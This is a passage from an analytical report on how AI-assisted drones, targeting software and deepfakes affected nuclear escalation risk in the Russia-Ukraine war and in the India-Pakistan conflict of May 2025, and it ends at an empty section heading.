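Mediators also work too slowly to stop a launch. A foreign minister needs hours to reach the right people and agree terms, far longer than a missile's flight between India and Pakistan. Mediation can end a series of conventional strikes, but it cannot correct a false alarm in time. If AI lets both air forces find and hit targets faster, they could do more damage before a mediator reaches either government.

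Relying on mediators can even encourage escalation. Moeed Yusuf, a scholar who later became Pakistan's national security adviser, argued in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018) that regional rivals in a crisis act partly to win over third parties. A government may raise its nuclear alert to make Washington intervene, with no intention of firing. American officials may understand the signal, but the other side's warning software would record only that the launchers had moved. Since the Simla Agreement of 1972, India has insisted on settling its disputes with Pakistan bilaterally, which makes it difficult to arrange in advance how a mediator would share satellite images or verify an alarm.

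## The war in Ukraine as evidence for the Euro-Atlantic

Ukraine has fought Russia's full-scale invasion since 2022 without nuclear weapons of its own or an ally pledged to defend it. Russia has not used its nuclear weapons. The war has given outsiders their longest look at AI-assisted conventional fighting involving a state with a large nuclear arsenal. Ukrainian drones have damaged parts of Russia's nuclear arsenal and the warning system that protects it.

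### What AI does on the battlefield

American officers in Wiesbaden, Germany, have helped Ukraine find targets since 2022. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that they called the locations they passed on "points of interest" to avoid calling them targets. Part of this work used Maven, the software that NATO has since bought. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps, and that it did far worse in snow. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, so Ukraine cannot count on this help.

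Alex Karp, who runs Maven's maker Palantir, went further in February 2023, saying that his company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. Nobody has published a count that would confirm this. Ukrainian gunners also find many targets with ordinary reconnaissance drones, whose operators watch the video themselves.

AI on the drones mainly counters jamming. A pilot flies a small drone by video link. If jamming cuts the link during the final approach, software on the drone tracks the target the pilot chose and steers into it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, wrote in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The figures do not come from a published trial, and results probably vary with the weather, the target and the jamming.

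### The strikes on early-warning radars

On 22 May 2024 Ukraine launched drones at a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia. A few days later it attacked another at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Both stations belong to the network that would warn Moscow of a nuclear missile attack. The War Zone's *Strike on Russian strategic early warning radar site is a big deal* described the first attack as apparently unprecedented.

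*Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reported that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of Armavir's two radars. The broadcaster RFE/RL described serious damage to the buildings that house them. At Orsk, the images showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar itself. Even limited damage can put such a radar out of action for a long time, according to an extract from The War Zone in Salisbury CND's *Ukraine attack on Russian early warning radar a big deal*. It can also remove the overlapping coverage that helps Russia recognise a false alarm.

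A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the stations were monitoring Ukrainian forces. Two specialists in nuclear forces, James Acton and Pavel Podvig, doubted that the radars were of much use for this, because the Earth's curvature hides low-flying objects. The lowest altitude that a radar can see at a distance d is roughly:

lowest visible altitude = d² ÷ (2 × Earth's radius)

The Earth's radius is about 6,370 kilometres, so at 500 kilometres, roughly the distance from Armavir to Crimea, its curvature hides anything below about 20 kilometres from the radar. This matches Podvig's figure in Charter97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’*. A drone flying at 1 kilometre would stay hidden until it was about 110 kilometres away. These estimates leave out the height of the antenna and the bending of radio waves, which let the radar see slightly farther. Acton found that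 Armavir could help detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles, which climb much higher, but only those fired at targets in a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea. He thought Orsk was even less relevant because it faces Kazakhstan.

Whether AI was used in these strikes is undocumented. SIPRI cited a radar strike in 2025 as an example of what AI-enabled drones could do, but Liang's detailed account does not mention AI. A radar building does not move, so a drone can reach it with stored coordinates and older navigation equipment.

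Washington complained to Kyiv, and an American official said that damage to the radars could hurt stability between Russia and the United States. On 3 June Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the Americans of failing to prevent the attacks. There is no public sign that Russia raised its nuclear alert. Its exercises with shorter-range nuclear weapons began on 21 May, a day before the first strike, so they cannot have been a response to it.

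### The attack on bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bombers with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) describes 18 months of planning and trucks carrying 117 drones in wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. The SBU targeted five bases, but the munitions meant for one of them, Ukrainka, exploded on the way.

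The SBU claimed to have hit 41 Russian aircraft in Operation Spiderweb. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* gives 41 as the number damaged or destroyed, while bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) says the SBU first claimed to have destroyed them all. Independent counts, including one in Militarnyi's *Operation Spider’s Web*, are much lower.

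| Who counted | Destroyed | Hit in total |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | Not consistently reported | 41 |
| US officials, speaking to Reuters | 10–11 | About 20 |
| Janes | 12 | 14, possibly 22 |
| Militarnyi | 13 | – |
| The Insider | 15 | Up to 23 |

Janes identified the destroyed aircraft as seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3s and a transport plane. The open-source analysts at Tochnyi found the same 11 bombers. Of these, only the Tu-95MS counted as a heavy bomber under New START. Russia had about 67 heavy bombers at the time, so it lost roughly a tenth of them. Bne IntelliNews reports that 41 aircraft would be a third of Russia's nuclear delivery systems, but this can only mean a third of its missile-carrying aircraft, because most of Russia's long-range warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines.

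The attack is a clear case of entanglement. In one video, a drone flies beneath a Kh-101, a conventional cruise missile, mounted under a Tu-95MS. Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy an aircraft that was firing such missiles at its cities, but the aircraft can also carry the Kh-102, the nuclear version.

AI played some role here, though probably a secondary one. The control software in the footage could send a drone along a programmed route and let a distant pilot take over through the Russian mobile phone network. Janes thinks that pilots probably flew the final approach manually. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". It did not say how many, and a drone can follow a route without machine learning. Recognising a particular aircraft at the end of the flight would be a better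 reason to call the software AI. Ukraine's main achievement was getting the drones close to the bases undetected, which took people, trucks and false roofs.

Russia's defence ministry said its forces had repelled the attacks in three regions, but admitted that aircraft had caught fire in Murmansk and Irkutsk. On 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine and called this a response to "terrorist acts". Tochnyi found that Russia cleaned up the parking areas and moved in replacement aircraft. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media says in *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* that Russia also had to relocate bombers. Russia did not attack a NATO member in return, and it announced no change in nuclear readiness.

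Ukraine has continued to hit aircraft with possible nuclear roles. In November 2026 it said it had damaged three MiG-31s at the Savasleyka air base. Aircraft based there fire the Kinzhal missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Russia has not confirmed the damage. Cole's *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* mentions earlier satellite images of fake MiG-31s painted on the tarmac and tyres piled on real ones. Both tricks could confuse software that recognises aircraft by their shape. A Russian military blogger mocked the tricks after the strike.

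### Russia's doctrine of November 2024

President Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. He had announced the main changes in September, while Western governments were debating whether to let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia. The document lists conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons and leaves the decision to the president.

| Event | Doctrine of 2020 | Doctrine of 2024 |
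|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Use possible if the state's existence is in danger | Use possible if there is a critical threat to the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus |
| Incoming attack | Reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles | Also reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border |
| Attack on sites needed for nuclear retaliation | Use possible | Use possible |
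| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | Not mentioned | Counts as a joint attack by both |

The clause on mass launches does not require the weapons to be nuclear, and it sets no number for "mass". Taken literally, the condition has arguably been met many times by Ukraine. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Claims Airfield Strike Damaged Five Russian Warplanes as Moscow Stays Silent* quotes the governor of the Samara region as saying that Russian forces shot down more than 145 drones there alone in one night in November 2026. Russia has treated the clause as allowing nuclear use without requiring it. The vague wording suits this approach, since an opponent who does not know the limit may stay further away from it.

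The 2024 wording also fits the war's most serious attack poorly, because the drones used in June 2025 took off inside Russia and never crossed its border in flight. The older condition, which covered attacks on sites needed for retaliation, applied more naturally to the bombers hit that day and to the radars hit a year earlier. Russia therefore had a published basis for threatening nuclear use before the 2024 revision.

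AI could affect the "reliable data" that the new clause refers to. In a large raid, Russian operators have to sort hundreds of radar tracks into drones, decoys, cruise missiles and aircraft, and they are strongly tempted to let software do it. If the software mistook decoy drones for cruise missiles, it could make a harassing raid look like the start of a major attack.

On the day Putin approved the doctrine, Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles at a depot in Russia's Bryansk region. Two days later Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not, and Russia notified Washington shortly before the launch. Moscow was signalling with a nuclear-capable weapon while trying to keep the Americans from misreading the launch.

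### Drones and missiles over NATO territory

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. According to NATO, Dutch F-35s, Polish F-16s, an Italian radar aircraft and German Patriot batteries took part in the defence. NATO said its aircraft had never before acted against potential threats in allied airspace (quoted in Charter97, 2025). Poland requested talks under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets any member bring a threat to the alliance's council. Such talks do not automatically lead to collective defence under Article 5. Estonia also requested Article 4 talks after three armed Russian MiG-31s spent over ten minutes in its airspace on 19 September.

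The number of incidents has risen since, but counts differ widely. Frederic Lemieux, a professor at Georgetown University, found six violations attributed to Russia in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 25 by 20 November 2026. EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila, ukazuje analýza dat* reports that 20 of the 25 were in Romania. A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, counted 144 drone incursions in 13 countries over 15 months, some of them over bases with American nuclear bombs and a French missile-submarine base. Johnson (2026), in *Russian Drones Have Violated NATO Airspace 144 Times*, presents all 144 as Russian. But according to EuroZprávy.cz, the five drones over France's submarine base in December 2025 were unidentified, so totals depend heavily on how researchers treat doubtful cases.

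Romanian figures suggest that much of the increase in drone entries there came from heavier fighting nearby. Romania's defence ministry counted nine unauthorised drone entries in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by about the start of December. Russian attacks on Ukrainian targets near the border rose from 28 to 123 over the same periods, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. That is about one entry for every three attacks in both years. Russia may still have knowingly accepted the risk that drones would stray into Romania, but the increase can be explained without a campaign to test the country. Some drones over the Baltic states may be Ukrainian ones that Russian jamming sent off course.

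The incidents have nonetheless become more dangerous. In May 2026 a drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați and injured a woman and a child. On 30 July a Kh-101 flew about 100 kilometres into Poland before it came down. NATO's council condemned the violations on 12 August, but Grosswald's *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence* notes that the council announced no new forces and that no member invoked Article 4.

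On 20 November three more Kh-101s fell in south-eastern Poland, about 35 kilometres from an exercise by European troops preparing for a possible post-war mission to Ukraine. Polish officials first reported two missiles and a drone, but prosecutors later identified all three as missiles. A Swedish pilot had permission to shoot one down but could not identify it clearly in bad weather, according to Világgazdaság's *Rendkívüli intézkedést hozott a NATO* (2026). If trained crews and investigators have trouble telling a drone from a missile, they cannot be expected to tell a Kh-101 from a nuclear Kh-102 in flight. Better recognition software could help them tell drones from missiles, but not a Kh-101 from a Kh-102, because the two look almost the same from outside.

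NATO held an emergency council meeting on 23 November and sent a radar aircraft to Poland. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the November missiles were probably a provocation. President Trump said the same month that Putin had been landing drones and "a couple of little missiles" in Poland "by mistake". Poland then asked whether allies could shoot down approaching missiles still over Ukraine. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said there was "no consensus", AP's *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* reports. Germany and Italy had reservations, according to Deschide.md's *NATO, divizată în privința dorinței Poloniei de a intercepta rachetele rusești*. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saw nothing controversial in Poland shooting down missiles in coordination with Ukraine. PBS News' *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns*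 (2026) also reports an American warning against letting the war spread.

In 2020, experts in the SIPRI project thought underwater drones were more likely than aerial drones to cause escalation in this region. Evidence from the war so far suggests the opposite. Aerial drones damaged the radars and bombers, and they account for most of the known incursions into NATO airspace.

### What the absence of nuclear use is worth

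The war can be read as evidence that nuclear thresholds are robust. Ukraine hit warning radars, destroyed bombers and invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and Russia responded with conventional weapons each time. Restraint was also in Russia's interest. It lost 11 bombers, but its land-based missiles and submarines were untouched, so it could still retaliate against any nuclear attack. A nuclear strike on Ukraine would have risked war with NATO and angered China and India, whose trade Russia needs.

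The other reading is that people are drawing lessons from a case that ended well by luck. Wilfred Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, makes part of this argument in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*. He writes that the results could have been catastrophic if Russia had seen the bomber attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. Rogozin, a Russian senator, had already speculated after the radar strikes that Washington might have directed them. Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that for a time in autumn 2022, when Russian troops were retreating, the White House put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent. The estimate may have been wrong, but the fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons does not show that the risk was low.

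Ukraine's attacks are too few to show that the risk of nuclear use is low. Three major attacks have hit Russia's nuclear forces or their warning system, at Armavir, Orsk and the bomber bases. If each had carried a 63 per cent chance of provoking nuclear use, all three would still have passed without it about one time in twenty. By the same standard, even 20 such attacks without nuclear use would be compatible with a risk of 14 per cent each. The attacks are also not a random sample. The United States withheld some weapons and restricted others because it feared Russia's reaction, so the riskiest actions may never have been taken.

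Russia's conduct after each attack is better evidence than the number of attacks. It replaced aircraft, complained to Washington and struck Ukrainian cities, as a government would if it still saw the war as conventional. This conduct makes it unlikely that limited damage to Russia's nuclear forces leads automatically to nuclear use, but does not show how much damage Russia would tolerate or how it would react if it misjudged who was attacking.

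### From Ukraine to a war with NATO

In a direct war between Russia and NATO, the United States, Britain or France could exploit a gap in Russia's radar coverage with a nuclear strike, which Ukraine could not do because it has no nuclear weapons. Armavir's radars cover the eastern Mediterranean, from which these countries' submarines could launch missiles. If the radars stopped working, a Russian general would have to consider that a nuclear attack might follow. The same damage would raise his estimate of the chance of an attack far more than it did in 2024, and he would be more likely to believe a false alarm.

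NATO would also have strong conventional reasons to hit the same targets. Bombers firing Kh-101s at Warsaw would be priority targets, and officers using AI could find and strike several bases in one night. The first large raid by NATO aircraft would meet the mass-launch condition in Russia's doctrine. Washington could press Kyiv not to strike the radars during the war in Ukraine, but in its own war NATO would have to restrain itself while losing aircraft to defences that the radars might support.

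On the other hand, Russia has more reason to hold back from using nuclear weapons against NATO than against Ukraine alone, because only an attack on NATO would risk nuclear retaliation. Both sides would know this, and it has probably helped keep the present war out of NATO territory. But the risk of retaliation gives much less protection against a mistaken first strike than against a deliberate one.

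The war's lessons about identifying weapons apply better to a larger war than its lessons about restraint. Bad weather, jamming and similar-looking weapons would cause the same errors in a larger war, and there would be less time to correct them. Even with the wreckage to examine, Poland took days to establish what had landed on its soil on 20 November.

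## The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

India and Pakistan bombed each other for four days in May 2025. Unlike in Russia's war with Ukraine, both sides had nuclear weapons, so the conflict can show how two nuclear-armed states behave when they attack each other directly. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence between the two since the Kargil War of 1999. The most detailed early reconstruction is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary. He finished it less than three weeks after the ceasefire and expected later evidence to correct parts of it.

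### Four days of fighting

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India released little evidence, but Clary writes that most governments accepted its conclusion because Pakistan had a long record of supporting militants. India then suspended the treaty that divides the Indus rivers between the two countries. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

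Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. It used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, along with artillery and drones. Two of the targets were deep in Punjab, Pakistan's political heartland, which India had not attacked since 1971. India avoided Pakistani military targets and called its strikes "non-escalatory". Within hours Pakistan had apparently shot down several Indian aircraft, which were still on the Indian side of the border. There is no evidence that either side's crewed aircraft crossed the border during the conflict.

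India said that Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles that night, which Pakistan denied. On the morning of 8 May, India sent Israeli-made drones that home in on radar signals, and said it had knocked out an air-defence radar in Lahore. India described this as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed their government's denial saw the drone attack as fresh aggression. According to NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan launched a second wave the next night that covered 36 locations.

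The heaviest attacks came on the night of 9–10 May. At about 1.45 am Pakistani time, Pakistan's chief military spokesman claimed that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed in India's own Punjab. Clary found no evidence for this and suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for its own missile attack or had misread signs of an Indian one. About 45 minutes later, India hit the Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad to wake people there. It struck at least 11 sites that night, including air bases and radars. Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time.

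| Question | India's account | Pakistan's account | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | Over 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | No reliable count, but Pakistan had worked to empty likely targets |
| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | No admission until weeks later | Six shot down | Evidence for up to four |
| Pakistani drone attacks before 9 May | Several hundred attacks | None took place | Videos of Indian air defences firing on both nights |
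| Damage to Indian bases on 10 May | Limited damage at four | Major damage at 15 | No meaningful damage confirmed by satellite images |
| Damage to Pakistani bases on 10 May | Successful strikes on 11 sites | Rafiqui air base successfully defended | Images confirm hits on most of the air bases, but none disabled |

The conflict appears to have killed fewer than 200 people. Artillery and small-arms fire in Kashmir caused many of these deaths, perhaps most, but attracted much less attention than the drones and missiles.

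### Nuclear signals and the ceasefire

Open nuclear threats were rarer than in many earlier crises between the two countries. The clearest signal came at about 7.30 am on 10 May, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026) reports that India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said in January 2026 that Pakistan's military had made no nuclear threat in talks with its Indian counterpart, and that the nuclear rhetoric had come from politicians.

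Washington became alarmed before the strikes on the air bases. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what CNN called "alarming intelligence", he telephoned Prime Minister Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. Clary thinks it could have shown preparations for missile launches or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. If it showed a change in nuclear readiness, the public never saw the most serious nuclear signal of the crisis.

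India's choice of targets could also have looked like preparation for an attack on Pakistan's nuclear command. The Nur Khan base is in the same military cantonment as the Strategic Plans Division, which plans nuclear operations, though the division's offices are over a kilometre from the base. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared strikes on its command systems next. A rumour that India had bombed a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills has very little support, and India's air force denied it. Still, Pakistani officers had to judge India's intentions that morning, without the satellite studies that outsiders later took days to complete.

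The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, early on 10 May and offered American help in starting talks. Pakistan's director of military operations then tried to reach his Indian counterpart on their hotline. He got no answer at first because, according to India, the Indian officer was in meetings. The two men agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon, and President Trump announced it before either government did.

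India says that the two militaries settled the matter themselves, while Pakistan publicly thanked Trump. The sequence of calls supports a mixed account in which American diplomats relayed the offer and the two officers made the agreement. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) quotes Trump telling Congress in 2026 that the conflict "would have been a nuclear war" without him. That claim cannot be tested. Both governments also had their own reasons to stop fighting. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes restraint in past crises to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force the other to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation.

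### What AI did

Indian officers have made the most specific claims about AI. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the conflict, said that AI had shortened the time between finding a target and striking it, while keeping a "human in the loop". ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* and The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* report his figures. The AI system combined 26 years of records with live data from drones, radars and satellites, and showed commanders the results on a single screen. The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor* reports that it predicted where a particular gun or missile unit would be on the border.

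The army has not published the test behind the 94 per cent figure, and outsiders have not confirmed the figure. It also means little without a comparison with predictions made without AI. If Pakistani gun crews return to the same prepared positions nine times out of ten, an officer with a list of old positions would be right 90 per cent of the time.

In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) infer from the claimed accuracy that one strike in 17 could have been wrong. That probably applies the figure too broadly. The army's system estimated the positions of units near the border, whereas the strikes that most escalated the conflict hit air bases, which do not move. An Indian air marshal, cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), said that India had needed fewer than fifty weapons to end the conflict. Planners could have aimed so few weapons at known buildings without machine learning.

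The system could matter more in a future crisis. Crews of the Nasr, Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile, would have to operate near the border. If India can predict where a conventional missile unit will set up, Pakistani planners have to consider whether it can also predict where Nasr units will, however well the software works.

Independent evidence is better for Indian air defence, but not for AI's role in it. Clary concludes from satellite images and other evidence that India largely defeated the drone waves and the ballistic missile attacks. Indian officials gave much of the credit to Akashteer, an automated network that merges radar data and helps assign targets to guns and missiles. No outside observer has been able to separate its contribution from that of the interceptors, the jamming equipment and the crews. PIB, the Indian government's press office, says that Indian aircraft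 jammed and bypassed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences in 23 minutes, but it does not attribute this to AI in its description of the mission.

Pakistan's air force mainly credited its success on 7 May to its work on the "electromagnetic operational environment" and its better picture of the battle. Some foreign analysts think Pakistan had linked its ground radars, radar aircraft and fighters more closely than India expected. Such a network can use machine learning but does not require it. The conflict therefore provides good evidence about drones, missiles and connected sensors, but the only evidence that AI improved targeting is the Indian army's own claim.

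### Did drones and missiles make it easier to strike first?

Sending a drone or a cruise missile across a border does not risk the capture of a pilot. India had faced that problem in February 2019, when Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and showed its captured pilot on television. Drones are also cheap enough to send in large numbers and small enough that a government can deny sending them. The Indian press reported that most of the Pakistani drones were basic models, which may have served to clutter Indian radar screens and reveal the positions of air defences.

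These advantages probably helped both governments approve attacks, but they did not remove the risk of escalation, and deniability increased it. Because Pakistan would not admit to its first drone attack, the two publics disagreed about who was retaliating against whom. India thought its reply was proportionate, but it had answered attacks on smaller Indian cities with strikes on Lahore and Karachi, the two largest cities in Pakistan.

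A second problem was that each radar India destroyed left Pakistan less able to stop a larger raid the following night. Officers in Rawalpindi therefore could not tell whether India was carefully matching Pakistan's moves or preparing for a major attack. India launched a larger raid on 10 May.

The weapons arguably made little difference to India's decision to retaliate. India sent soldiers across the Line of Control in Kashmir after an attack in 2016 and aircraft into Pakistan after another in 2019, and it would probably have retaliated in 2025 with whatever weapons it had. Stand-off weapons, which aircraft or ground crews can fire from a safe distance, mattered more for the scale of the campaign. They let India hit targets across Pakistan on 7 May and again on 10 May, despite losing aircraft on the first day.

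SIPRI's experts had expected mistaken reactions to drones to become dangerous in South Asia only late in a conflict in which both sides had armed drones. India and Pakistan now both have them, and the May 2025 conflict went from the first drone attack to strikes on air bases in about two days. No known nuclear alert began with a drone, so the experts' prediction has not been disproved, but the conditions they considered distant can now arise within days.

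### Fabricated media

On 8 May a deepfake video circulated in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to regret the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference in December 2024 by matching the journalists' clothes and seating. The forger had added a voice that was almost certainly AI-generated. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) reported the next day that Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had confirmed the forgery. The Pakistani campaigner Nighat Dad said that only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu words showed that the video was fake (RNZ, 2025).

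News18 Bangla broadcast part of the video, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal reported it as a Pakistani admission before they rewrote or removed their stories. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, measured how widely this and other false claims spread on the social network X. The table draws on ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) and on the fact-checkers' reports.

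| False or unconfirmed item | How it was made | Views on X | Who repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani spokesman admits losing two jets | AI voice added to old video | 824,800 for the leading copy | At least four Indian news outlets |
| President Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | AI-altered video | 793,300 for one copy | Other X accounts |
| India has destroyed Karachi port | False posts, some with footage of an American plane crash | 2 million and 2.9 million for two posts | At least ten Indian news channels |
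| Pakistani montage threatening India | Clip from a video game | 2.4 million | An official Pakistani government account posted it |
| Pakistan reports a radiation leak | Forged letter, after the ceasefire | No published count | Verified X accounts and an Indian website |
| Pakistani commander declares a nuclear alert | Said to be AI audio; unconfirmed | Unknown | Two later articles |

Most of the false items that spread furthest did not need AI. The false story of an Indian attack on Karachi relied on invented reports and old pictures. On 9 May the port's X account said that an Indian strike had caused heavy damage, but the port later blamed hackers for the post. The Indian navy had prepared to attack Karachi but never did, according to South Asian Voices. The same publication mentions deepfakes in which the two prime ministers admitted defeat, and wrong answers from Grok, the chatbot that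 many people on X used to check what they were seeing.

Corrections were rare and slow. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington, examined 437 misleading posts on X and found user-written corrections on 73 of them (17 per cent). The researchers chose posts that worried them, so the share does not apply to X as a whole. ISD found that a deepfake of Trump received a correction within a day, while the two most-viewed copies of the Chaudhry video received none. People were quicker to recognise the forgery of the world-famous Trump, although General Chaudhry's words mattered more to the fighting.

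#### The reported nuclear alert

Several writers cite a fake recording in which a senior Pakistani commander declares a nuclear alert after the strike on Nur Khan. The earliest known account is *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), an opinion article that a doctoral candidate in Islamabad published in Modern Diplomacy that July. She does not name the commander or say where the recording appeared. Nazir and Imtiaz repeated the story almost a year later and linked to her article as their source. The fact-checkers who documented the other forgeries do not appear to have examined any such clip. Thousands of clips circulated that week, so the recording may have existed, but both articles rest on a single unsupported claim and should not count as evidence that AI nearly caused a nuclear crisis.

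The documented nuclear forgery was a "Radiological Safety Bulletin", issued in the Pakistani government's name on about 13 May, which announced a radiation leak in the north of the country. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, pointed out that it was full of spelling mistakes. Pakistan's climate ministry denied issuing it, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Fact-check*. According to another rumour, a nuclear warhead had exploded at an Indian missile depot. DFRAC's *Fake News of Nuclear Warhead explosion and radiation leak at Beas* cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which said that no facility in either country had released radiation. The bulletin built on the Kirana Hills rumour, which Indian television had been discussing, and journalists were soon asking the American government whether it had sent a team to Pakistan. Both governments had stopped firing by then, but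 three days earlier the same bulletin could have persuaded readers that India had begun to attack Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

#### Whether forgeries reached decision makers

Fabricated material took up officers' time and entered official statements. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said that countering fake news had taken 15 per cent of the effort during the operation. Pakistan's state news agency published reports of invented victories, including the destruction of an Indian S-400 air-defence system, according to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025). Odisha Bytes reported that Indian government fact-checkers had accused the real General Chaudhry of showing a misleadingly edited television clip at a briefing.

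There is no documented case of a commander ordering or cancelling an attack because of a forgery. The closest possible case is a hotline call on the morning of 10 May in which, according to an Indian journalist close to the government, Pakistani officers raised fears of an imminent attack on the port of Karachi. False reports that the port had been destroyed had been circulating for more than a day. But the Indian navy was at sea and ready to strike, which is enough to explain the call. Clary also suspects that the journalist may have got some details wrong.

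Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, argues that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly a nuclear one. His evidence, the false broadcasts and General Chauhan's remarks, shows that disinformation was common and distracting, but not that it changed what either government believed about the other's forces. SIPRI's yearbooks differ in emphasis. The 2025 edition, quoted in ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*, warned that disinformation and strikes on nuclear-related sites risked a nuclear crisis. A year later, SIPRI's researchers wrote that "both sides took deliberate steps to keep the conflict at the conventional level", according to Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026).

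The public may have been a more important audience for these falsehoods than the generals. Indians who had seen false television reports of Karachi burning had reason to ask why their government stopped on 10 May when it was apparently winning. Such questions could make it harder for a government that needs popular support to accept a ceasefire. The forgery showed Pakistan's spokesman, Chaudhry, admitting a defeat, but the most escalatory falsehood of the four days came from Chaudhry himself. He announced an Indian missile attack that had not happened, less than an hour before India launched a real one.

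### The missile that India fired by mistake

The two countries had already faced a serious accident in calmer times. On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile took off without authorisation and flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan. It came down near the town of Mian Channu after less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

Both governments handled part of the incident badly. India did not immediately warn Pakistan through the military hotline. Pakistan announced the intrusion on 10 March, and India admitted the next day that it had launched the missile, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had broken procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar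 missile in return but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong.

Pakistan's restraint in 2022 is encouraging, but it depended on the circumstances. A single missile in peacetime, heading for no obvious target, looks like a mistake. Few people would have believed that the same radar track was an accident at 2 am on 10 May 2025, when India was about to fire BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. India also took two days to explain the 2022 missile, and the entire 2025 conflict lasted only four.

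Pakistan's radars detected the missile correctly, although Modern Diplomacy's article treats the accident as an example of faulty detection. The accident happened because Indian crews mishandled their own weapon. Better image recognition would not have prevented it, and a telephone call was the quickest remedy.

### What changed afterwards

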